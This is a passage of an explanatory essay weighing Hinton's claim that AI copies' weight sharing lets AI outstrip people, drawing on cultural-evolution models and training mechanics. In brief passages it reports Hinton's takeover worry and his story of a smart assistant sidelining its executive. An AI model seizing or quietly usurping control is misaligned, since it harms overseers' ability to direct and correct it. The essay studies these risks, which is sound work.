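# Human culture and AI-assisted people as an answer to the knowledge-sharing advantage of digital AI

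## Hinton's argument about shared knowledge, and the reply

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI systems possible. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Since leaving Google in 2023, he has argued in lectures and interviews that digital AI will become more intelligent than people. One of his main reasons is that identical copies of an AI system can pool what each has learned, whereas people have to explain things to one another a sentence at a time.

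A common reply is that people pool knowledge too. They have language, writing, schools and scientific journals, and no doctor or engineer relies only on personal discoveries. People will also use AI, so the comparison that matters may be between AI working alone and people working with AI. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have each defended versions of this reply. The reply is reasonable, but it combines several claims, and one can be true while another is false.

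### What a network learns, and where it keeps it

A neural network consists of many simple, connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one unit pushes the next to switch on or stay off. Hinton often describes weights as votes. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, he gives the podcast host Yascha Mounk a long example of a network that distinguishes pictures of birds from other pictures. A unit near the input might detect a short vertical edge. It takes positive votes from three pixels on the left and negative votes from three pixels on the right, so it switches on only when the left side is brighter. Units further in combine edges into possible beaks and eyes, and units beyond those combine a beak and an eye into a possible head.

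Training sets these weights automatically, starting from random numbers. Suppose the network gives a picture of a bird a 55 percent chance of being a bird. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase or decrease would have improved the answer, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. After a huge number of these adjustments, the weights hold whatever the network has learned. Language models train by predicting the next word of a text, so they don't need labelled pictures, but their knowledge is also stored in the weights. On the podcast *Diary of a CEO* in June 2025 (transcript from The Singju Post), Hinton described a small piece of learning as one unit's vote for another going from 2.4 to 2.5.

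Since the weights are just numbers, anyone who has the file can load it onto a second computer, which will execute the same instructions and behave in exactly the same way. If every machine running the network were destroyed, the owner could restore it by loading the stored weights onto new machines, which is what Hinton means when he calls digital intelligences immortal. But digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacture because two of them have to do the same thing every time, as Hinton points out in the abstract of his November 2023 talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*

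A brain avoids this by using whatever its particular cells do. Hinton calls this analog computation, and it makes copying impossible. A complete list of the connection strengths in one person's brain would be useless to anyone else, because the other person's neurons respond a little differently and have different connections. What somebody knows therefore dies with them unless they have taught it. Hinton treats teaching as imitation, in which the younger brain learns to produce the outputs of the older one. Engineers use a similar method called distillation, in which they train one network to imitate the outputs of another, and it works even when the two share no weights. The abstract for his Cambridge lecture, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), calls distillation between people "a slow and painful process".

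### Ten thousand copies

Copies of one network have a quicker way to share knowledge. Each copy reads different material and calculates how it would change its own weights to absorb it. The copies then exchange these proposed changes, and each applies the average. They all end up with the same weights, which reflect some of what each copy read. This report calls the process weight sharing. Hinton called it "very democratic" in a podcast passage that appears in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*.

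Hinton's best-known image for how digital AIs share knowledge comes from the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, in May 2023. He asked the audience to picture 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns. At a conference the same month, he contrasted this with how people ordinarily share knowledge. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton said if he has learned a lot of quantum mechanics, getting someone else to understand it is a long and painful job.

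He also estimates the size of the gap. In the *Diary of a CEO* interview he said a sentence holds about 100 bits of information and guessed that two people talking manage perhaps 10 bits a second. Copies of a large network average something like a trillion weights, which he counts in the passage on CEOInterviews as an exchange on the order of a trillion bits, or ten billion times as many as in a sentence. His own summaries of the ratio vary widely. On the podcast he said "billions of times", while the abstract for a talk that same month, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, describes digital systems as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". An unsigned summary of a January 2026 lecture in Hobart, Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), gives a billion bits against 100, a ratio of ten million. These figures are rough capacities for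 networks of different assumed sizes, not measurements, and all they have in common is that the gap is enormous if bits are the right measure.

Hinton uses the sharing argument to explain how a large language model can hold so much knowledge with so few connections. He told the hosts of *StarTalk*, in a transcript also from The Singju Post, that a human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections and a large language model has about a trillion, one percent as many. Yet he reckons that the model holds thousands of times more knowledge than any one person. He attributes the difference to experience. A person lives for two or three billion seconds and can attend to one thing at a time, while many copies of a model can train on different parts of the data at once and merge the results. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he says he had always assumed that AI would get smarter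 by becoming more like a brain, and then realised that digital systems already had something much better.

In the November 2023 abstract, Hinton argues that because digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge", it could become much more intelligent than people, perhaps soon. He adds that people could probably not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control. He explained this last step more fully in December 2024, in the Nobel Prize organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. He said that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, and that the only good example he could think of was a baby controlling its mother, which took evolution a great deal of work to arrange. He put a 50 percent chance on AI smarter than people arriving within about four to nineteen years, and in the same interview he called anyone certain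 of either a good outcome or a takeover crazy.

So the conclusion has two parts, that people fall behind AI in what they can do and that they may then lose control of it. Weight sharing is only one reason to believe the first part. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton gave another at a New York event in May 2026. He argued that language models can get far smarter without much more data, by reasoning from what they already hold and correcting the contradictions they find. Game-playing programs did something comparable when they stopped copying experts and began to play against themselves. Even a complete answer to the sharing argument would not address this second argument.

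The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the New York talk by denying that AI researchers are creating "beings". That dispute is about minds and experience. The reply about shared knowledge does not depend on it, because a system with no inner life could still outperform people at every job.

### The reply in five premises

Hinton usually compares digital AI with a single human being. In the BBC interview, the 2023 abstract and the Bristol abstract, he says that chatbots know more than "any one person". The reply begins with an objection to this comparison.

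Its later steps use two terms. A human–AI team is one or more people working with AI, where a person can change the result. An AI-only system is one or more AI systems that do a task from start to finish with no person involved. On *Diary of a CEO*, Hinton described how his niece answers letters of complaint to a health service. A chatbot drafts each reply, and she checks it and occasionally tells the chatbot to revise it. She and the chatbot are a human–AI team. If the service sent the drafts unread, it would be running an AI-only system, even if her name were at the bottom of every letter.

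The whole reply then looks like this:

1. Human power comes from groups and the knowledge they have accumulated, and very little of it from single minds.
2. The gap in sharing between copies of an AI and people is much smaller in its effects than it is in bits.
3. What AI systems learn enters the common stock of knowledge, meaning the knowledge, tools and records that anyone in a society can draw on. People can use it there, and they go on adding to it.
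4. Human–AI teams match AI-only systems.
5. They continue to match them as AI does more and more of the work.

If the first premise is true, having more knowledge than any one person does not by itself make a model more powerful than people. A model could easily hold thousands of times as much knowledge as one person and still fall short of several billion people with their libraries, laboratories and firms. But on its own, the premise helps Hinton's argument nearly as much as it hurts it, because ten thousand copies of a model are also a group. If a group's power depends on how well its members pool what they learn, a group that pools it almost perfectly should be very powerful. Anyone who accepts the premise therefore needs to explain why the copies would not win.

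Premise 2 is supposed to provide that explanation, which would block the step from exchanging more bits to gaining more useful knowledge. Some material for it comes from a January 2023 interview, On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, in which Hinton described words as pointers to large patterns of activity in the head. A very short pointer can call up a great deal if the listener already has the pattern, which is why two physicists can settle something in a sentence. A listener who lacks the pattern gets almost nothing from the same sentence, as in the quantum mechanics case. How far premise 2 holds therefore depends on who is talking to whom and on how much of a trillion-number update is new information.

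The third premise, if true, means that people need not be left behind even if AI learns faster. For example, a doctor can prescribe a drug that an AI system found, even if the doctor could not have found it. But the premise could fail in two ways. People might be unable to absorb what AI systems discover, since teaching is slow and painful whether the teacher is a person or an AI. Or they might stop contributing, because if everyone asks a chatbot, fewer people may bother to write down what they have worked out for themselves.

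Premise 4 answers the first part of Hinton's conclusion. If people with AI do as well as AI alone, AI has not surpassed people in any way that would take away their work. Hinton accepts something close to this. He told On the Media that he expected "some kind of symbiosis" that would make people far more competent. He also agreed when the host of *Diary of a CEO* quoted the saying that a human using AI will take your job, not AI itself. But he drew a gloomier lesson from it. His niece used to spend 25 minutes answering each letter and now spends five, so the health service needs a fifth as many people to answer them. He made an exception for work such as medicine, where people would happily consume five times as much.

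The saying is easy to confuse with premise 4, but it is a weaker claim. It compares a person who has AI with a person who does not, and nearly everyone expects the first to win. Premise 4 requires a person with AI to keep up with AI working alone. The niece's five minutes don't show whether this is true, because nobody has said how good the letters would be if she never looked at them.

If true, premise 5 would rule out the word "soon". Evidence for premise 4 always comes from existing AI systems, while Hinton is talking about future ones. When asked what would be left for people once machines had replaced physical labor and routine intellectual work, he said that some kinds of creativity might remain for a while, but that with superintelligence "nothing remains". If premise 4 is true and premise 5 is false, the reply describes a transition of unknown length.

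The first two premises are meant to show that AI's advantage in sharing knowledge is smaller than it looks. The other three would support the reply even if the advantage were as large as Hinton thinks, because if they are true, people have a part in it too. The reply can therefore do without premise 2. Losing premise 4 would be much more serious, because a rich common stock of knowledge would then be at least as useful to AI-only systems as to people.

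### Two things that "match" can mean

Premises 4 and 5 can refer to either output parity or control parity. Output parity means that human–AI teams achieve results as good as those of AI-only systems, and as fast. Control parity means that the people in those teams still understand and decide what is done, whatever the output. Most versions of the reply, and most of the relevant experiments, are about output.

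One of Hinton's own stories shows how a person with a smart assistant could get good results without clearly being in control. He imagines a company whose very dumb chief executive has a very smart assistant. The executive suggests what the company should do, the assistant makes it all work, and the executive feels great. The company's results could be as good as any rival's, but it is doubtful that the executive controls anything. Hinton says that the man does not realise he is not really in control, and then that in some sense he is. This is Hinton's good scenario, and in the bad one the assistant starts to wonder why the company needs the executive.

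An organization can also have control parity and still perform worse than its competitors. Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to read and approve every diagnosis an AI system makes. If the doctors understand the cases and actually make the decisions, the hospital has control parity. But it may be slower than a competitor that has dropped the rule, or less accurate if the doctors overrule correct diagnoses.

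If teams of people and AI keep matching the output of AI alone, that is enough to block the claim that people fall behind. It doesn't answer the claim that people lose control, because a team can match AI's output by letting the AI decide. To answer that part of Hinton's warning, premises 4 and 5 must hold for control as well.

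## How human groups accumulate knowledge

The reply to Hinton begins with the premise that human power comes from groups and the knowledge they have accumulated. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the mathematical study of cultural evolution, supported this premise with an example quoted in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018). To live in the Kalahari desert, the !Kung San have to know which plants are edible, how to find water and how to make arrow poison. The Inuit need very different skills to live on the Arctic ice. Both peoples have the same kind of brain, but they inherited different knowledge from earlier generations, and no single person among them could have invented it.

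### The ratchet

Human groups build up knowledge and skill over generations because people learn from others and add improvements. Researchers call this cumulative culture, and it produces more than one person could invent alone. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, a device that moves in only one direction. Somebody invents a crude version of a tool. A later user improves it and others adopt the improvement, perhaps without changing it for many generations, until somebody improves it again.

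Animals can learn from one another without accumulating improvements. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, which experimenters introduced, but the habit has developed no further. Mesoudi and Thornton count a tradition as cumulative only if it meets four conditions: an individual changes its behaviour, others learn the change, the change improves performance, and these steps repeat to produce successive improvements.

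Homing pigeons meet all four conditions. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, a pigeon learned a route home over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with an inexperienced partner. The researchers then replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, and repeated this for five "generations". The birds at the end of these chains flew shorter routes than lone birds or fixed pairs that had repeatedly made the same journey. Mesoudi and Thornton found only one other animal study that met every condition, and it was also about birds. When researchers gave chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a three-stage puzzle, the animals failed to build on what they had learned.

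So cumulative culture in this minimal sense is not unique to people. But pigeons can shorten a route only up to a point. Mesoudi and Thornton list five further features that they have so far found only in human culture. People make discoveries that depend on earlier ones, such as the series of partial solutions to the four-colour problem in mathematics. They develop several solutions to one problem, like the bow and the spear-thrower, and they combine ideas from separate traditions. They put old inventions to new uses, as when shipbuilders hung rudders on the kind of iron hinge made for cathedral doors. And their inventions create new problems, as when cars created a need for better car tyres.

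Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that human culture is distinctive in the range of things it can come to include. They compared it with animal cultures and with other non-genetic ways that parents affect their offspring. Several of these also accumulate changes. A young leafcutter ant queen, for example, takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and over millions of years the ants' fungus has become genetically different from the wild kind. Such systems eventually stop developing. Human culture, Morgan says in Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), "can accumulate but then it never has to stop". He suspects that this is because we can hold long plans made of smaller plans. Even cooking breakfast for his sons involves fetching pots, adding ingredients in the right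 order, stirring and serving, each with its own steps.

Derex (2021), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, similarly distinguishes getting better at using a natural effect from learning to use new ones. A better bow still relies on the spring of bent wood, while a gun relies on exploding powder. He attributes the great diversity of human culture to the discovery of new effects.

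Open-ended growth may also be hard to achieve. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2026) describes a computer model that represents a society's techniques as one string of zeros and ones, and its needs and goals as another. A society gained resources when the two strings matched well, gained more when they were long, and spent those resources on further changes. Most simulated societies ran out of resources. Growth continued without limit only in rare cases where techniques and goals evolved in response to each other. If the model is roughly right, having many good learners is not enough, because a society also has to keep finding new things worth doing.

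### Henrich's model of gain and loss

The most influential model of cumulative culture covers only a single skill that people copy imperfectly. The anthropologist Henrich (2004) built it in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* to explain why a society might lose useful skills. Suppose each generation of basket makers tries to copy the best one from the generation before. Most fall short because they misunderstand or forget a step, but a few do better than the person they copied, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment. Baskets improve over the generations only if the gains made by those few outweigh what everyone else loses.

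Henrich's formula for the average change in skill from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

where

- z̄ is the group's average skill, and Δz̄ is the change in it;
- N is the number of people who learn from one another;
- α is the amount by which the most common copying result falls short of the person copied;
- β measures how widely the results of copying vary;
- ε is a mathematical constant, about 0.577;
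- ln N is the natural logarithm of N, which grows ever more slowly as N increases.

The formula is the gain from choosing the best person to copy minus the average loss from copying imperfectly. Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. In a group of N people, the best person is then on average β ln N above the group's mean, so everyone would gain that much by copying that person perfectly. The most common result of copying is α below the person copied, but the long tail raises the average by εβ, so the average loss is α − εβ.

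Skill holds steady when Δz̄ = 0, which happens when ln N = α/β − ε. The critical group size is therefore

N* = e^(α/β − ε)

A group smaller than N* gradually loses the skill. If α is seven times β, the exponent is 7 − 0.577 = 6.423, and N* is about 616 people. A skill that is harder to copy, with α eight times β, needs about 1,674 people. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the number of people needed by about 2.7.

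Henrich illustrates the consequences with a group that shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000. Working the formula through for skills of three levels of difficulty gives the following:

| α/β | People needed to keep the skill | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +1.87β | +0.48β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87β | −0.52β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13β | −1.52β |

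The same fall in numbers only slows progress in the easiest skill, but the middle one stops improving and starts to decay. Henrich therefore expects a shrinking society to lose its most difficult techniques while its simple ones continue to improve.

Two other consequences of the formula matter for comparing people with AI. First, variation among copiers helps, because it produces the exceptional person for the next generation to copy. Second, each additional learner adds less than the last. Ten times as many learners add only about 2.3β to the change per generation, so reducing α by that amount would help just as much.

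### Do larger groups keep more skills?

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea in a computer game in 2013. According to *Bigger groups make better tools* in Science News Explores, they divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each man watched a short video on making an arrowhead (the simple task) or a fishing net (the complex one). He then tried to draw one in the game over 15 rounds and could imitate others in his group. Larger groups were better at keeping both tools and at improving them. Nature reported that larger groups also did better in an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues the same year.

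Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data from the game and concluded that larger groups had done worse. They disagree with Derex about what to expect of a large group. By the last round, eight of the pairs were drawing only arrowheads, compared with five of the groups of four, two of the groups of eight and one group of sixteen, out of a dozen or so groups of each size. But a group of sixteen is more likely than a pair to include someone who can draw a net, even if its members learn nothing from one another. In *Derex et al. reply* (2014), Derex and colleagues estimated that a person playing alone would have an 80 percent chance of sticking to arrowheads. At that rate, both members of a pair would do so 64 percent of the time and all sixteen members of a large group about 3 percent of the time, which is close to what happened.

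This answers the charge that large groups made their members worse. It also means the experiment gives little sign that large groups made anyone better at preserving the net. The share of individuals who drew nets rose with group size, but by no more than chance could explain. Derex and colleagues reply that the theory expects group size to help by providing more people who might keep a skill. Their reply is fair, though the mechanism it describes is modest.

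Having more people to copy can even hinder improvement. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which participants made paper planes and could study those made by one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over the generations only when people could learn from just one earlier maker, and those participants improved about as much as people who worked alone. People with more planes to study had access to better ones, but they may have had too much to remember. In Henrich's model, everyone finds and copies the best person without effort, so this limit doesn't arise.

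Studies of real societies have also had mixed results. In 2010 Kline and Boyd compared 10 fishing and farming peoples in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. But in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only two supported population size. These were Kline and Boyd's study and one by Collard of 45 food-producing societies. In four of the other six, only measures of environmental risk were related to technological complexity. Neither of the two supporting studies accounted for division of labour, which is more common in large societies and could produce complex tools by itself.

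The count leaves out another favourable result. Collard and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of food-getting tools among 40 such societies, and 39 percent of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. Risk of food shortage did not explain the relationship. Population size therefore seems to explain differences in tools better among farmers and herders than among hunter-gatherers, a possibility that *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* also raises.

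The difference may arise because researchers are counting the wrong population. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016), a reply to the critique, points out that N is the number of people who share information. A census of one tribe or language group may badly underestimate this number, because hunter-gatherers often have extensive contact with neighbouring groups. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a weak correlation can always be attributed to unmeasured contacts.

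### The dispute over Tasmania

Tasmania was Henrich's original case. Rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the islanders had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these plus hundreds of others, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. The islanders had lost some of their tools. At the Rocky Cape site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one 4,000 years ago, and bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

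Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He left out children and assumed that men and women had separate crafts, which gave about 1,000 people learning any one skill, or 800 without the elderly. According to the table, that is enough people to maintain a skill with a ratio of 7, but not 8. However, he had no measurements of α or β for any real tool, and hoped that experimental archaeologists would supply them.

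He argues that the islanders would have had a use for the missing tools. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar but colder climate and hunted many of the same kinds of animal. They had bows, several kinds of spear, fishing nets, sewn clothes and durable canoes, and they had stayed in contact with larger populations to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on islands off northern Australia, had little outside contact and tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting technology among 23 foraging peoples.

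Vaesen and colleagues dispute Henrich's account of Tasmania. They say that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. According to them, the islanders went on making more complex things, including woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, and passed on long songs and stories. Henrich instead describes the boats as crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull along by swimming beside them.

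They also reject the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Field studies suggest that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people copy only a parent, or only the most common way of doing something, group size does not affect skill. If a group loses its best fishers and its catch falls from 100 fish a day to 90, it can practise more, trade for food or accept the smaller catch instead of giving up nets.

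Henrich's 2004 paper already contains an answer to the point about parents. If people copy the best person a fraction p of the time and a parent the rest of the time, the right-hand side of his formula is multiplied by p. This slows change but leaves the critical population the same unless p is zero. Henrich and colleagues add that even in societies where parents teach first, people later update what they know if they see someone more successful. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans. But the formula leaves average skill unchanged when p is zero, which is right only if children lose nothing on average when they copy a parent. If they did lose something, a group would need more people to keep its skills.

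Henrich and colleagues deferred their response to the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depends on it. The Tasmanian case is too uncertain to prove that isolation destroyed difficult skills. Premise 1 can hold without it, because the premise requires that people depend on accumulated knowledge, not that population size determines how much of it they have. Neither side doubts that a !Kung hunter learned most of his craft from others.

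### The collective brain

In 2016 Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich used the term "collective brain" for a population whose members build on one another's work. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the smartphone and satellite navigation as examples of things such a population can produce but no individual could invent. Experiments summarised in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* have found that if people copy whatever has worked best, a technique can improve over generations even though nobody knows why it works. Reasoning about causes may still help, according to the encyclopedia.

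As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, showed with a mathematical model that this growing burden can limit further accumulation. Division of labour relieves the problem by letting a blacksmith, for example, spend years on metal and leave carpentry to somebody else. In Henrich's formula, dividing a population equally among ten crafts reduces N for each craft by a factor of ten, which lowers the predicted gain in skill by 2.3β per generation. Specialists still gain overall if practice reduces their copying losses by more than that.

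Specialisation also makes a group fragile, since a few deaths may remove everyone who knows a craft. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* introduces work by Ben-Oren and colleagues, who found that specialisation can give a population a larger repertoire while making it less able to survive a sharp fall in numbers. Writing offers some protection, because a book can outlive every expert on its subject. It also lets a reader learn from someone who lived centuries earlier or on another continent. But books help only those who know enough to follow them, and a written recipe may leave out something that its author did without thinking.

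Markets let people use knowledge without acquiring it. Someone who buys a nylon fishing net benefits from what chemists, machine builders and oil workers know, but needs to know only how to fish. If a raw material becomes scarce, the price of nets rises, which gives the buyer a reason to make the old net last even if they never learn about the shortage.

Science adds ways of checking claims and publishing results, so researchers can rely on measurements made by strangers. It also combines ideas from distant fields, as inventors do. American patents must list the earlier patents they build on. Mesoudi and Thornton cite a study by Youn and colleagues, which found that the share of patents combining two or more earlier ones has risen since 1870, and that such combinations are now much more common than other inventions.

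These institutions are the strongest support for the first premise. For example, airlines can fly aircraft even though no engineer knows how to make every component of one.

### The same theory with digital learners

Defenders of the reply, such as Katja Grace, can draw on all this, but Henrich's formula does not require the learners to be human. Accumulation depends on how many learners there are, how accurately they copy and how much contact they have with one another, and digital systems could have an advantage in all three.

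When a company copies a file of weights exactly, α and β are both zero, so the change in skill is zero for any N. A single stored copy is therefore enough to preserve a skill that a human society might need thousands of people to maintain.

But perfect copying produces no improvement. When people copy each other imperfectly, they sometimes lose knowledge and sometimes improve it by accident. Digital systems can separate the two. An operator could make exact copies of a network, have each try something different, test the results and copy the best version to every machine. If none worked, the operator could restore the previous version and lose only the time and resources used. People can do the same with a written design, but not with a craftsman's manual skill.

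The objection that nobody reliably copies the best person is also much weaker for digital AI. Foragers learn from parents and neighbours, and may have no way to find out who makes the best nets. An operator with ten thousand copies of an AI can give them all the same test, if the task has one. For work whose quality is hard to measure, such as judging a research plan, the operator would have the same problem as the foragers.

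The theory also gives reason to doubt that ten thousand copies are worth as much as ten thousand people. Even in Henrich's formula, each extra learner adds less than the one before, and extra learners add less still if they all try the same thing. Contact between learners can also reduce variety, and in the experiments summarised in *Trade-offs*, partially connected groups were among those in which culture was more likely to accumulate. Henrich's formula fits weight sharing only loosely, because weight sharing as Hinton describes it averages what the copies have learned, while Henrich's learners choose the best. Experiments are needed to find out how far groups of AI agents accumulate knowledge in practice.

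Human groups are naturally varied. A nurse in Lagos and a farmer in Peru have different training and problems, so they notice different things. Copies of one network start out identical, so what they can learn from one another depends on how different their work makes them.

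## How copies of an AI share what they learn

The reply's second premise is that AI's advantage in sharing knowledge has much less effect than its size in bits suggests. Hinton's image of 10,000 people who all know whatever one of them learns is based on data-parallel training, a real procedure that engineers use for nearly all large language models. But the copies exchange far less knowledge than the number of bits suggests, and they usually stop sharing weights altogether once a company releases the model.

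### One step of training

Each copy uses backpropagation on its own batch of text to calculate a gradient, a list with one number for every weight. Each number shows how fast that copy's error would rise if the weight increased. The machines average their gradients, and every copy then makes the same update:

w_new = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

where

- w is the list of weights before the step, and w_new is the list after it;
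- K is the number of copies;
- g₁ to g_K are the gradients that the copies calculated;
- η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose a tiny network estimates how many minutes a courier needs for a delivery. It multiplies the distance in miles by one weight and the number of floors by another, then adds the results. Both weights start at 1. Copy A trains on a delivery one mile away on the ground floor, which took 3 minutes. Copy B trains on a delivery next door, one floor up, which took 2 minutes. The network predicted 1 minute for each. If the error is half the squared difference between the predicted and true times, the gradient for each weight is the predicted time minus the true time, multiplied by that weight's input.

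| | Gradient for miles | Gradient for floors |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | −2 | 0 |
| Copy B | 0 | −1 |
| Average | −1 | −0.5 |

With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight for miles rises to 1.5 and the weight for floors to 1.25 in both copies. Copy A now predicts longer times when there are stairs, although its own data included none.

Averaging also halved what copy A learned from its own example, since its weight for miles would have risen to 2 if it had trained alone at the same learning rate. With 10,000 copies, a fact that only one of them reads contributes one ten-thousandth of the update. Engineers can partly make up for this with larger steps, but a network usually has to be trained on a fact many times before it can recall it. It is therefore too strong to say that the copies "automatically know" what one of them learns, even during training.

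A single machine that read about both deliveries before changing its weights would calculate the same average and end up with the same weights. In data-parallel training, the copies therefore learn what one machine would learn from the same material, but in less time.

Even the time saved has a limit. Each gradient is a noisy estimate of the best direction to move in, and averaging K of them reduces the random error only by a factor of the square root of K. Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found that a network needs roughly S × (1 + B₀/B) training steps, where B is the amount of data that all the copies together read per step, S is the minimum number of steps, and B₀ depends on the task. When B equals B₀, training takes 2S steps. With ten times as many copies, reading ten times as much data per step, it takes 1.1S steps, which saves 45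 percent of the time. Since B₀ is larger for harder tasks, companies can make good use of thousands of machines, but each additional machine still helps less than the one before, as each additional learner does in Henrich's formula.

### What the copies need to have in common

Averaging works only if a given weight does the same job in every copy. This rules out networks with different architectures (arrangements of units and connections), and usually also networks with the same architecture that started from different random weights. For example, the first unit of a layer in one bird-recognition network might detect beaks and the second eyes, while in another network the order is reversed. Both networks work, but averaging them gives a network in which each of these units responds weakly to both beaks and eyes, and which may recognise neither.

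Networks that start from the same trained model can be trained separately and then combined. In *Model soups* (2022), Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues trained many versions of one image model with different settings and averaged their weights. The average was often more accurate than the best single version and took no more computing power to run. Merging lets engineers train specialists without any link between them. However, one specialist's changes may cancel another's, and this risk grows the further the two have diverged.

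Exchanging gradients at every step also requires very fast links. The gradient of a network with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 billion bits a second needs 160 seconds to send that once, and a fast home connection of a billion bits a second needs nearly four and a half hours. Training repeats this exchange many thousands of times. In *DiLoCo*, Arthur Douillard and colleagues (2023) let eight groups of machines train on their own for hundreds of steps between exchanges. The resulting language model performed as well as one trained with exchanges at every step, and its machines communicated 500 times less.

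Distillation works even between networks with different architectures. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean (2015) trained a small network to imitate a large one that recognised handwritten digits, but left every 3 out of the small network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It could do this because the large network had given it a probability for every digit, not just a single answer. The large network might give a certain 2 a small probability of being a 3, and enough of these probabilities together convey what a 3 looks like. A human teacher rarely provides so much detail. But a student network still needs its own training, and it learns little about subjects that the examples don't cover.

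### How much a person can take in

Hinton's figure for people was a guess, but researchers have measured the rate. Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that speakers of all of them convey about 39 bits a second. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research centre (CNRS), gives a range of 5 bits per syllable (a choice among 32) to 8 bits (a choice among 256). Speakers of languages with less information in each syllable make up for it by speaking faster, at nearly eight syllables a second compared with about five for the languages with more.

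*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements of many other activities and reports a typical rate of about 10 bits a second. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English carries only about one bit per character because readers can predict most of what comes next, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Rates for perception are similar. A champion who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studied it for 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, which works out to 11.8 bits a second. The same method gives 13 bits a second for listening to English and 28 to 45 for reading.

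These rates put a ceiling on what anyone can learn from other people. Someone who takes in language for ten hours a day, at 39 bits a second, for 50 years receives

39 × 36,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 26 billion bits

which is a little over 3 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister reach a similar total, about 30 billion bits, for somebody who memorises at 10 bits a second day and night for a century. The number of people writing makes no difference to the result. If eight billion people wrote down everything they knew, each reader would still get 26 billion bits of it at most, so the limit on human sharing is at the receiving end. Libraries and the internet give people a better choice of what to read, but no more time to read it.

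### Bits in a gradient and bits of knowledge

By Hinton's count, copies of a large model exchange about a trillion bits at a time, or nearly 40 of these lifetimes. But most of those bits carry no useful knowledge. Yujun Lin and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Gradient Compression* that 99.9 percent of the gradient exchange was redundant. In their method, each machine sends only the largest numbers in its gradient and accumulates the rest until they are large enough to send. This made the messages 270 to 600 times smaller without reducing the trained networks' accuracy.

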